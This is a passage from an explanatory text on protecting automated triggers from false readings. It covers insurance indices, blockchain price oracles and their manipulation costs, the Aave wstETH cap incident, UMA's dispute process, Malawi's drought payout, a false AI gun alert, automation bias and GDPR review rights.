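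The earlier example of 1,000 farm-seasons shows the difference. A rainfall index paid in 70 of the 100 seasons when the crop failed and in 50 of the 900 when it didn't. Suppose the insurer adds a satellite measure of how green the fields are, and later a survey of local harvests. Assume that each is as accurate as the rainfall index and that the three make independent errors.

| Evidence and rule | Failed seasons paid, of 100 | Good seasons paid, of 900 |
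|---|---|---|
| One accurate rain gauge | 70 | 50 |
| Three accurate rain gauges, any rule | 70 | 50 |
| Rainfall or satellite | 91 | 97 |
| Rainfall and satellite | 49 | 3 |
| Two of rainfall, satellite and survey | 78 | 8 |

Three gauges that agree give the same result under every rule. With two kinds of evidence, the insurer can reduce either misses or false triggers, but only by increasing the other. With three kinds and a majority rule, both fall. False triggers fall especially sharply, from 50 to 8, because two different measures are rarely wrong about the same good season.

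Real measures would do worse than this because their errors would overlap. A week without rain while the crop is flowering might ruin the grain but leave the season's total rainfall normal and the fields green. The rainfall index and the satellite would then both miss the loss, so a majority vote would miss it even if a survey found it. An insurer can check for such overlaps by counting how often, in past seasons when one measure was wrong, the others were wrong too.

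A different kind of evidence can also be easier to manipulate. The finance ministers who criticised Jamaica's bond wanted to combine air pressure with something like an official declaration of emergency. A declaration could reflect flooding and damaged homes, which a barometer can't measure, but the government that issued it would receive the money. If either signal were enough to trigger a payment, investors would have to trust the government not to declare an emergency just to collect. If the bond required both, the declaration could prevent some undeserved payments, but it wouldn't have helped Jamaica after Beryl.

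## Waiting, averaging and capping changes in a reading

Many false readings don't last, so a system can also protect itself by slowing or pausing its response, which designers do in four ways. A delay makes the system wait for a set period before acting on a reading. An average replaces the latest reading with the mean over a window of time. When the readings are prices, this mean is called a *time-weighted average price*. A rate limit caps how much the reported value can change per hour or per update. A halt stops the action when the readings look wrong, until a timer runs out or a person restarts the system.

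The earlier example of a $1,400 loan against ten tokens shows how waiting, averaging and capping differ. The tokens trade at $200 each, and the lending program liquidates the loan if the reported price drops below $175. With the delay in the table, the program checks the price again an hour later and liquidates only if it is still below $175.

| Safeguard | False price of $50 for one minute | False price of $50 that stays | True price falls by $1 a minute |
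|---|---|---|---|
| None | liquidates at once | liquidates at once | liquidates at $175 |
| One-hour delay and second check | no liquidation | liquidates after 60 minutes | liquidates at $115 |
| 30-minute average | no liquidation | liquidates after 5 minutes | liquidates at $160 |
| Limit of $20 an hour | no liquidation | liquidates after 75 minutes | liquidates at $125 |
| Halt after a 10% fall in one minute | no liquidation | no liquidation until restart | liquidates at $175 |

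Every safeguard stops the one-minute distortion. If the false price persists, the delay and the rate limit gain about an hour, which helps only if somebody notices the error and can cancel it. Without the second check, the delay would pass on the old reading, and this borrower would be liquidated an hour after a one-minute distortion.

As the last column shows, the lenders lose $250 if the collateral sells at $115 a token, because it brings in only $1,150. The halt does well here only because the true price falls slowly. If the price dropped from $200 to $120 within a minute, the halt would block a liquidation that the lenders needed, and a borrower in trouble might fake a sudden fall to trigger the halt. A false price that falls gradually can also get past a halt, as the agents' sales got past the exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

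Whether a false reading lasts depends on how hard it is to maintain. Someone who heats a thermometer has to stay beside it. But the Colorado farmers tampered with rain gauges for long enough to lower two-month totals, and the attacker at YieldBlox faced almost no other traders who might have corrected the price. Forged reports take little effort to repeat. At Bonzo, the false price stood for 45 minutes until a genuine update replaced it. An hour's delay with a second check would have stopped that loan, but the faulty verifier would presumably have accepted another forgery an hour later.

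A rate limit also restricts how wrong one forged report can be. With a limit of 10 percent per update, the attacker at Ostium could have reported bitcoin at no lower than about $54,000, instead of $5,000. Reflexer's *Dampened Security Module* combines such a limit with a delay to give people more time to respond to an attack.

### What it costs to distort a price over time

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculate what an attacker loses by multiplying the price in a constant-product pool by r. If the pool holds y dollars at the start, the loss is

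y(√r + 1/√r − 2).

In the $1 million pool described earlier, raising the price from $1 to $4 costs $500,000, the same amount the arbitrageurs gained. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. If arbitrageurs corrected the price in every block, keeping it at $4 for an hour would cost 300 times as much, or $150 million.

Müller and colleagues propose comparing the cost of holding a distortion for a given time with the most an attacker could gain in that time. They leave precise bounds on multi-block attacks to later work. They also note that some blockchains limit how many transactions can use one pool at once, which slows the attacker but also the arbitrageurs.

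An attacker can manipulate an average without holding the price at a false level for the whole period. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives the example of an oracle that averages prices over 100 blocks. An attacker can double the average by keeping the price at twice its true level for all 100 blocks, or by raising it to 101 times its true level for one block. In the $1 million pool, the formula above gives a cost of $12.1 million for holding the price and $8.1 million for the single spike.

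The cost of the spike rises more slowly than the length of the window. Over 400 blocks, the spike costs $18.1 million, only 2.2 times as much as over a window a quarter as long. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, had challenged the assumption that the cost rises in proportion to the window's length. For windows shorter than about 33 blocks, holding the price costs less than the spike.

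A geometric average, which multiplies n prices together and takes the nth root, gives a spike less influence than an arithmetic average does. Suppose one block in a half-hour window of 150 blocks has four times the true price. The arithmetic average rises by (149 + 4)/150 − 1, or 2 percent, and the geometric average by 4^(1/150) − 1, or 0.9 percent. To raise the average by 20 percent with one block, an attacker needs 31 times the true price with an arithmetic average and more than 700 billion times with a geometric one. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022), in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, estimated the money needed at $709 billion in one large pool on Uniswap, the exchange where they worked.

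However, the geometric average gives less protection against an attacker who needs a low price to liquidate someone else's loan. A single block can lower a 150-block arithmetic average by at most 0.67 percent, even if the price falls to zero, but a geometric average has no such limit.

### Attackers who control several blocks

These costs depend on arbitrageurs being able to trade, and an attacker who controls consecutive blocks can keep them out. Since September 2022, Ethereum has assigned blocks in advance to validators, who put up money for the right to propose them. A validator with two blocks in a row can distort the price in the first and restore it at the start of the second, paying little beyond the pool's fees. ChainSecurity calculated that a validator with 0.15 percent of the total stake, then about $35 million, would get two consecutive blocks every 62 days on average. The attacker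 would still need about $9 million to make the trade that produces the spike in the $1 million pool.

A geometric average keeps the sum an attacker needs out of reach if the distortion lasts one block, but Adams and colleagues found that the sum falls from $709 billion to $978 million if it lasts two. For a two-block distortion, the attacker needs three blocks in a row, which a validator with 1 percent of the stake would get about once in five months and one with 10 percent about 181 times a month.

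One proposal is to add a rate limit to the average. If the recorded price could change by a factor of at most 2.5 per update, moving the half-hour average by 20 percent would take about 30 distorted blocks. A validator would need around 40 percent of the stake to expect that many blocks in half an hour. Genuine price changes would take longer to register, but few assets change in value by a factor of 2.5 within 12 seconds.

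Another suggestion is to use the median price over the window, which a few extreme blocks hardly affect. According to a reply to *Median prices as alternative to TWAP*, however, this makes longer attacks cheaper. An attacker must hold the price at a false level for the whole window to move an arithmetic average to that level, but for only about half the window to move the median there.

Lenders now rely less on these averages. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* reports that the lender Euler switched several markets from averaged prices to Chainlink. According to Electisec, Uniswap's fourth version has no built-in average, though developers can add one. Müller and colleagues write that most oracles in use combine data from outside the blockchain.

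Some programs that do use averages choose very short windows. The security firm Zellic, in *TWAP interval too short*, criticised a 60-second window, which covers about five blocks. Another security firm, Hacken, illustrates the risk with a five-block average. If ETH trades at $2,200 in four blocks and an attacker pushes it to $500 in the fifth, the average drops to $1,860, which is enough to liquidate a sound loan.

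### Averaging can create basis risk

Averaging readings protects a payment only if the payment is based on the average. If someone makes a thermometer read 4°C too high for 12 minutes, the 24-hour mean rises by 4 × 12/1,440, or about 0.03°C. But the same error can set the day's maximum, as probably happened in Paris. To raise the daily mean by 1°C, the attacker would have to keep the reading 4°C too high for six hours.

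But switching to the mean changes what the contract covers. Suppose a fruit grower buys insurance against frost, and the temperature drops to −3°C for two hours on a night when it would otherwise have been 3°C. The frost can kill the blossom, but it lowers the daily mean by only half a degree, so a trigger based on the mean would probably miss the loss. A better compromise would be the lowest half-hour average, which still captures a two-hour frost but reduces the effect of a few minutes of tampering.

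### How many readings are enough?

Delays and windows tend to be round numbers, such as an hour or 30 minutes. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1945) showed how to derive the wait from the error rates that the user can accept. His test takes readings one at a time and ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way.

Suppose the action depends on whether the temperature is 20 or 21°C, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1°C. For each reading, the test calculates how many times more likely that reading would be at 21°C than at 20°C, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. Here the logarithm equals the reading minus 20.5, so a reading of 21.3 adds 0.8 and a reading of 20.1 subtracts 0.4.

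The system acts when the total reaches an upper threshold, and concludes that the event hasn't happened when the total reaches a lower one. Between the two, it takes another reading. If α is the accepted chance of a false trigger and β the accepted chance of a miss, Teng and Ertin (2015), in *Wald-Kernel*, give the approximate thresholds as

upper = ln((1 − β)/α) and lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With 1 percent false triggers and 5 percent misses, these are 4.55 and −2.99. When the temperature really is 21°C, each reading adds 0.5 on average. The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. The average number of readings is then about

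(0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99)/0.5 ≈ 8.4.

A test with a fixed number of readings would need 16 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates this low or lower needs fewer readings on average than Wald's. Cutting false triggers from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the average only from about eight readings to 13.

The formula assumes the total lands exactly on a threshold, but in practice it overshoots. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that the usual thresholds therefore don't guarantee the stated error rates. In the temperature example, the overshoot makes errors rarer than planned but raises the average number of readings to nearly ten. Moving both thresholds about 0.6 closer to zero brings that number back to roughly eight.

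The readings also have to be independent. If random errors tend to persist for an hour, eight useful readings take about eight hours, however often the sensor reports. Tampering is a worse problem than persistent errors because it can make the test finish sooner. If the true temperature is 20°C and someone heats the sensor by 4°C, each reading adds about 3.5 to the running total and the system acts after two readings. Spacing the readings out would force the attacker to heat the sensor for longer.

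### MakerDAO's one-hour delay

MakerDAO, now called Sky, lends a dollar token named DAI against collateral. Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)* describes how the system delays prices. For each type of collateral, the module stores a current price, which the lending program uses, and a next price. An hourly update makes the next price current and fetches a new next price. Authorized people can freeze the updates if the next price looks false, or erase both prices if a false one is already in use. The last resort is to shut down the whole system.

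The module doesn't check the price again before using it. If it fetches a false price at 11:00, that price takes effect at noon even if the source was correct again by 11:05. The protection therefore depends on people checking the next price in time, and they may have much less than an hour to do it. The module counts time from the start of the hour, so if one update comes late, at 10:59, and the next at 11:00, a false price fetched in the first can take effect within a minute. Sky accepted this so that people would know exactly when to check.

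The delay also lets everyone see the next price in advance, as DeFi Saver, a company that helps borrowers manage their loans, pointed out. Borrowers can use the warning to add collateral, but other people can use it to take money from the lenders. Suppose tokens fall from $200 to $120 while the lending program still uses $200. Anyone can buy ten tokens for $1,200, borrow $1,400 against them and never repay, for a profit of $200. This can happen without manipulation if the price falls by more than the lender's safety margin. Adams and colleagues warn of the same danger when an average lags behind the market.

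Old prices caused losses in the crash of March 2020. ETH fell by more than 40 percent in less than 24 hours, according to Consensys. Demand overwhelmed the Ethereum network, and Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports that the price feeds failed to update because transaction fees had risen sharply. Liquidations came late, and $4.5 million of DAI had no collateral behind it. CoinDesk (2020) cited reports that a stuck feed had also caused needless liquidations after ETH recovered. If so, the same lag caused both missed and false triggers.

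These losses don't measure the effect of the planned delay alone, because the congestion also stopped borrowers from adding collateral and kept bidders away from the auctions, where at least one liquidator bought ETH for nothing. MakerDAO kept the delay. In March 2025, an executive vote at Sky changed the price sources for ETH and wstETH, another form of collateral, but left the module in place.

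Waiting causes a different problem in insurance, because a payment after a disaster helps most in the first weeks. If Jamaica's catastrophe bond had waited for the final report on Hurricane Melissa, the country would have gone without $150 million until then.

### The price cap that liquidated 34 accounts

On 10 March 2026, a rate limit meant to stop manipulation caused false liquidations at Aave, a leading blockchain lender. The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ETH deposited to earn rewards. As the rewards accumulate, its exchange rate against stETH, a related token worth about one ETH, rises by 0.06 to 0.08 percent a week. A sudden jump would suggest manipulation, so Aave limits the rate it accepts:

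ceiling = recorded rate + permitted growth since the recorded date.

If the reported rate is above the ceiling, Aave uses the ceiling. The ceiling rises faster than the real rate, so it gradually becomes too high to give much protection unless someone refreshes the recorded rate and date from time to time. Chaos Labs, the firm that managed Aave's risk settings, had built an automated agent to do this. *Post-Mortem*, the firm's report on the incident, gives the figures for the agent's update.

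| Exchange rate | What it was |
|---|---|
| 1.1572 | recorded rate before the update |
| 1.2282 | true rate seven days earlier, which the agent tried to record |
| 1.1919 | highest rate the contract would record |
| 1.1939 | resulting ceiling |
| about 1.229 | true rate at the time |

Raising the recorded rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282 required an increase of 6.1 percent, but the contract allowed only 3 percent every three days, which limited the new rate to 1.1919. That limit did not apply to the recorded date, which the agent set to seven days earlier. The contract therefore calculated the ceiling as though the true rate had been 1.1919 a week before. A week of permitted growth added only 0.002, so the ceiling was 1.1939, which was 2.85 percent below the true rate.

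Aave began to value wstETH at the ceiling. The affected borrowers were using a mode that allows large loans against closely related assets, so they had little margin. Aave liquidates a loan when its health factor, which compares the adjusted value of the collateral with the debt, falls below 1. A health factor of 1.02 dropped to 0.99. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, which The Block valued at about $26 million and Rekt at $27.78 million.

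Chaos Labs cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to one token in both affected markets and corrected the recorded rate by hand. Four days later, it and another Aave contractor proposed restoring the limits in *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime*.

### Who was at fault, and what would have caught it

Chaos Labs maintained that neither the price cap nor the agent's design was flawed. It later accepted responsibility as the operator but called the incident a "narrow edge case". The recorded rate was more than a year old. With regular updates, the agent would never have needed to raise it by 6.1 percent at once.

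LlamaRisk, another firm that advises Aave on risk, blamed the agent's software. The contract's 3 percent limit was fixed and public, so the software should have produced only updates that worked within it. LlamaRisk added that the fault would have appeared every time anyone simulated the update on a copy of the blockchain.

LlamaRisk's account is more convincing. Chaos Labs' defence depends on a record that old being unusual, but when LlamaRisk reviewed Aave's price ceilings in late April, 16 of the 21 it listed for updating relied on records over a year old. According to Rekt, Chaos Labs had over 1,200 earlier sets of updates without an incident, but that is little evidence of this agent's safety because the faulty update was its first.

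Checking the new ceiling against the true rate before the update would have been enough to prevent the liquidations, since the ceiling was 1.1939 and the true rate was 1.229. Chaos Labs said it would add this check, with a margin for expected growth. It also planned to match the date to the rate that the contract could record. By the figures above, dating the rate of 1.1919 about 130 days back instead of seven would have made the ceiling equal to the true rate. Under the plan, people would intervene if catching up required too many automatic steps.

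LlamaRisk asked for a simulation before every update, an independent review of the worst update that each agent's limits allow, and the power to co-sign changes. It wanted to co-sign because outsiders could see only what reached the blockchain, not the software behind it. This would give LlamaRisk a larger role, but the request is reasonable because a second party could easily have spotted the error. That party would have needed time to look, however, and Rekt found that the update took effect one block after the agent posted it, which is about 12 seconds on Ethereum.

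Forum members also asked whether Aave could pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the reported rate. Chaos Labs replied that a pause might interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. This is a good reason to keep the cap when deciding how much to lend, but a weaker reason to liquidate immediately. The true exchange rate of wstETH moves by less than 0.1 percent in a normal week, so a short pause after a 2.85 percent fall would probably have cost lenders little.

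Leaving the ceilings unchanged was also risky. In LlamaRisk's April review, the ceiling for sUSDe, an interest-bearing dollar token, was 52 percent above the true rate. If an attacker had inflated the reported rate that far, Aave would have valued $100 of collateral at $152. At the highest liquidation threshold that LlamaRisk lists for the token, 94 percent, Aave would have treated a loan of up to $143 as sound. LlamaRisk proposed updating the recorded rates and cutting sUSDe's permitted growth from 50 percent a year to about 11 percent.

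### Paying the borrowers back

The borrowers lost much less than $26 million, because most of the collateral that liquidators took paid off the borrowers' own debts. TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put the loss at about 512 ETH. The low price caused 383 ETH of this, or about 2.85 percent of the collateral's value. The other 130 ETH or so was the bonus that Aave deducts from a borrower's collateral in any liquidation and gives mostly to the liquidator.

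TokenLogic, which works for Aave, proposed that Aave's treasury refund the full amount plus one ETH as a goodwill payment. Aave had already recovered 141.6 ETH from a company that assembles Ethereum blocks, and 13.3 ETH in its own liquidation fees. One of the traders later returned another 41.6 ETH after negotiations, which left the treasury with a net cost of about 317 ETH.

One forum member supported the refund but objected to the treasury paying for it. They argued that Aave's contractors would have no financial reason to test their work properly if the treasury covered every mistake. They wanted the firm responsible to repay the treasury, directly or through deductions from its fees.

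## Human review, dispute and appeal

Refunding Aave's borrowers didn't undo their liquidations. Compensation without reversal is often the only remedy left once an irreversible action has gone through.

An operator can have someone review an action before the system takes it. A system can also propose a result and leave it open for a *challenge window*, a period when anyone may dispute it before it becomes final. After the action, anyone it harmed can appeal to have it reversed.

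| Kind of check | Who starts it | Errors it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | the operator | false triggers, because the reviewer normally sees only the actions the system proposes |
| Dispute during a challenge window | anyone who notices in time and can put up the money | errors in either direction, if someone stands to lose from each |
| Appeal afterwards | the person harmed | wrongful refusals and other harms that the victim knows about |
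| Compensation without reversal | the person harmed, or the operator | losses that somebody can prove and somebody will pay for |

In the earlier example of 1,000 farm-seasons, the index paid 120 times, and 50 of those payments went to farms that hadn't lost their crop. A reviewer could find all 50 errors by checking the 120 payments. To find the 30 failed crops that the index missed, the reviewer would have to check the other 880 farm-seasons.

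The 30 farmers whose crops failed without a payout have reason to appeal, while the 50 who were paid despite a good harvest do not. If all 30 appealed and won, the insurer would make 150 payments for 100 crop failures, and the average cost per season would rise from $120 to $150. Appeals would make the policy more accurate but also more generous, and every farmer would pay for that through a higher premium.

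A wrong result in a prediction market always costs one side money, so somebody has a reason to object whichever way the error goes. In lending, a borrower who loses sound collateral to a mistaken liquidation knows exactly what is missing, but a missed liquidation spreads the loss over many lenders, who may not learn of it until they try to withdraw.

### How much an appeal process corrects

Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the process corrects 80 errors and leaves 920. Better judges would barely change this, because 900 people would still be wrongly refused even if every appeal succeeded. Doubling the share who appeal, with the same success rate, would leave 840 errors.

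YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with a library of copyrighted material, has an even lower appeal rate. YouTube's transparency report for the first half of 2021 lists about 722 million claims against videos, nearly all of them automatic. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5 percent, and won 60 percent of those disputes, or around 2.2 million. If 1 percent of the undisputed claims were also wrong, the system would have left about 7.2 million errors in place, over three times as many as it corrected.

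The 60 percent figure is weak evidence about undisputed claims, because people mostly dispute when they expect to win. It also may not accurately measure how many disputed claims were wrong. A dispute goes first to the rights holder who made the claim, and they can drop it because it isn't worth defending.

Figures for health insurance in the United States are close to those in the hypothetical example, though people as well as software make the decisions. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed federal data on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older people. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 81.7 percent of those, so fewer than one refusal in ten was overturned. Some of the other refusals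 were presumably correct, but many patients who didn't appeal probably had cases much like those that won. A patient who needs treatment this month may not be able to wait for a decision on an appeal.

### How UMA settles a question

UMA, the oracle behind most Polymarket contracts, is called an optimistic oracle because it accepts an answer unless somebody disputes it during a challenge window. Every question comes with written instructions for resolving it, a reward for a correct answer, and a set bond size and window length.

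A proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with the reward.

On Polymarket, the first dispute only restarts the process with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token. They first have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence and argue in UMA's chat channels. Those who have staked tokens, or locked them up in order to vote, then vote secretly for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An outcome wins if it receives at least 65 percent of all staked tokens. Stakers who voted for another outcome, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority. Resolving a question this way takes four to six days.

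The vote is meant to settle on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Voters cannot see each other's votes and each wants to be in the majority, so they have a reason to vote for the truth, which is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

Published dispute rates for UMA vary because they count different things. Nechepurenko found disputes against about 1 percent of Polymarket proposals, UMA put its own rate at around 1.3 percent in August 2025, and Kota gives 1.5 percent. UMA also states that 99.8 percent of requests settle without a token vote, which is compatible with these rates because most disputes only restart the question. In Nechepurenko's data, 1,403 of 1,604 disputes led to a new request and 198 apparently went to a token vote, or about one vote for every 800 proposals.

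After a restart, a new proposal typically arrives within five to 50 minutes. The median time from the second dispute to settlement was about three to four days, depending on the version of Polymarket's software.

### Who finds it worth objecting

A low dispute rate can hide errors, because people with little at stake may have no financial reason to object. UMA pays a successful disputer part of the losing proposer's bond. Suppose that part is half of the $750 bond, or $375, and ignore the second round. A bystander with no bet risks $750 to win $375, so objecting pays only if the chance of winning is above 67 percent. Someone with $100 at stake in the market needs a chance of at least 61 percent, and a trader with $20,000 at stake needs only 4 percent. Large errors in busy markets should therefore attract objections, but a mistake that costs 200 people $50 each may go unchallenged even though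 they lose $10,000 in total.

The same bond has to discourage false proposals. If a proposer would make $10,000 from a wrong answer and lose $750 if anyone objected, the attempt is profitable on average when the chance that nobody objects is above 7 percent. Two hours is a short time in which to object, especially when most of the people who care about a question are asleep.

UMA has since restricted who may propose. UMA explains that Polymarket can now limit a market to approved proposers, which cuts down on careless and premature answers, while anyone can still dispute. According to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, a company named Risk Labs keeps the list and admits accounts with a record of accurate proposals. (Polymarket's guide still describes proposing as open to anyone.)

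Disputes have been rarer under the newer software, which allows approved lists. In Nechepurenko's data, 144 of 55,132 first proposals on that version were disputed, about one in 380, compared with one in 39 on an older version. Approved lists may explain part of the difference, but the two versions handled different questions in different periods, and the records don't show which requests enforced a list.

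### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, many traders concluded that the voters had decided a question wrongly, and that one voter had done so deliberately. The contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had reached no official agreement. Traders had put about $7 million into the market.

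Suspicion fell on an account called BornTooLate.eth, which had voted "yes". By CoinDesk's count, it held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, which made it one of the five largest stakers. UMA's supporters denied that this was a governance attack and defended how the oracle had worked. Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon and against its users' expectations, but said this was not a "market failure". It promised clearer rules, but it refused refunds and the result stood.

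"No" wasn't the correct answer on 25 March either, because a deal could still have come before the deadline. UMA's voters can return a question as too early to answer, and on the reported facts they should have.

The claim that one holder captured the vote is harder to establish. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and the largest 13 more than 65 percent. Those figures date from some months after the dispute, but if the shares were similar in March, even the five largest wallets together could not have reached 65 percent unless other voters also chose "yes".

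The process may still be open to manipulation, because the penalty for losing gives honest voters a reason to follow a large holder. Someone who believes the answer is "no" but expects "yes" to win also expects to lose tokens by voting honestly. *SoK* describes this danger when a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early. Secret ballots make it harder to copy a vote, but they can't stop a large holder from announcing one. The five largest stakers, voting together, could also have kept any other outcome from reaching the required 65 percent.

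UMA's main defence against a corrupt majority is the value of its token. Stakers have to wait a week to withdraw, so if they voted for a false outcome, the price should fall before they could sell. If a token is worth $1 and a scandal lowers the price by 10 percent, a holder of 1.3 million tokens would lose $130,000, which a large enough winning bet would more than cover. The deterrent is therefore weakest for a voter who owns a modest share of the tokens and has a large bet on the market. *SoK* adds that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

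Complaints continued after the minerals dispute. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit from this July alleging that Polymarket's method of settling the truth is open to manipulation. An allegation in a lawsuit isn't evidence, but Polymarket's traders do have to trust judges who are free to bet on the cases they decide.

Other disputes have been about the meaning of a word. One market, with more than $200 million in trading, asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the voters decided that this wasn't a suit. Some traders alleged that a few large holders had too much control, which UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on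 peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". More evidence wouldn't settle questions like these, since everyone could already see what Zelensky was wearing. The contracts' rules were a poor proxy for what traders thought they were betting on, so a vote either way would disappoint some of them.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Human review is expensive, so an operator might want people to review only the answers likely to be wrong. Kota tested this on his three models' answers to the 1,189 Kalshi questions. He sorted the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

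| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, less confident | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% | 89 |

If people checked everything except the unanimous, confident answers, the system would settle 47 percent of the questions by itself and 12 errors would go unreviewed. Checking only the split votes would cut the work from 626 questions to 211, but the extra 415 checks seem worth making because about one in four would find a mistake.

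The reviewers make mistakes too. If they were right 95 percent of the time, they would get about 31 of their 626 questions wrong, more than the 12 wrong answers that never reached them. The whole system would then be right about 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the models' majority vote. Kota also chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions he used to measure accuracy, so more than 12 wrong answers might bypass review on a new set of questions.

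A person could easily fix some of the models' mistakes. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models treated the lack of a recorded price as a reason to answer "no". A reviewer could look up the index in a minute, but one who received only the same ten articles might do no better than the models. Being able to check other sources therefore matters as much as human judgement.

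AI models could also help to decide disputes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and let them search the web. The best three agreed with UMA's final decision 88 to 90 percent of the time. This doesn't measure accuracy, because in a case like the minerals market, a model would score a point for repeating the voters' mistake. The researchers also relied on telling the models to ignore anything published after the decision, and a model that didn't fully obey could have found the answer in the news.

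Wen and colleagues had less success predicting which questions would end in a dispute. The best model was given the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 others and classified 57 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An operator therefore can't save much effort by reading the rules in advance and reviewing only the contracts that look ambiguous. The researchers attribute most disputes to unclear or changing events, which become visible only later.

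### Malawi's maize

Review can correct basis risk if the reviewer is allowed to question the index as well as the reading. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency that insures governments. ARC's model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought will affect, and ARC pays when the estimate is high enough.

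The government declared a national disaster in April 2016, and assessments on the ground estimated that about 6.5 million people would need food aid. ARC's model had estimated around 21,000, far too few for a payment. The error came from an assumption about maize, not from a misreading of the rainfall. The model had been set up for varieties that take four months or more to mature, but many farmers had switched to ones that take about three. A dry spell that does little harm to a slow-maturing crop can hit a fast-maturing one while its grain is forming.

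ARC checked what farmers had planted, changed the assumption and ran the model again. The new result triggered a payment of about $8.1 million, which ARC announced in November 2016 and Malawi received in January 2017.

The correction depended on Malawi having its own count of hungry people to check the model against, and an insurer that belongs to the African Union and was willing to reopen the case. Most policyholders have neither. An individual farmer who had lost a crop and received a letter quoting the rainfall index would have found it much harder to get anyone to examine the maize assumption. The review also took so long that the policy lost its main advantage, fast payment, since the money arrived nine months after the government had declared a disaster.

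Probably no one would have asked for the same review, either, if the wrong assumption had produced a payment that Malawi didn't need. An insurer that corrects its model only after complaints will gradually remove only the errors that hurt its customers. Checking the crop assumptions before each season would also catch the errors that help them.

### A cancelled alert and a handcuffed student

A correct review does not help if the action goes ahead anyway. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's AI weapon-detection system flagged a possible gun in security footage from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside after football practice with an empty crisp packet.

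The school district's safety staff looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, unaware of this, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because its system was meant to flag a possible threat for people to check.

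The people who checked the image got it right, so better reviewers wouldn't have helped. The alert went to the principal without their confirmation, and cancelling it could not stop the response it had started. If alerts were sent only after reviewers confirmed them, the principal would not have received this one. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response to a real gun, which is a serious drawback, but a check that runs alongside the action offers little protection against a false trigger.

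### Reviewers who follow the machine

A more common worry is that the reviewer simply agrees with the system. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the evidence at hand contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience helped, but even they chose the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

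If results like these held for Kota's scheme, a reviewer who saw the models' answer first might accept most of the 191 errors among his 626 doubtful questions. One simple remedy is to hide the answer until the reviewer has given their own, although the review then takes longer because the reviewer has to work out each answer from scratch.

Reviewers also have practical reasons to agree with the system. Overruling it usually takes more explanation than approving its decision, and a reviewer who rejects a correct gun alert will get far more blame than one who approves a false alert. UMA writes a similar incentive into its rules by penalizing minority votes, though its voters defer to one another rather than to a machine.

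### What the law requires

The best-known legal right to human review is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may automate such decisions when this is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, with safeguards of its own.

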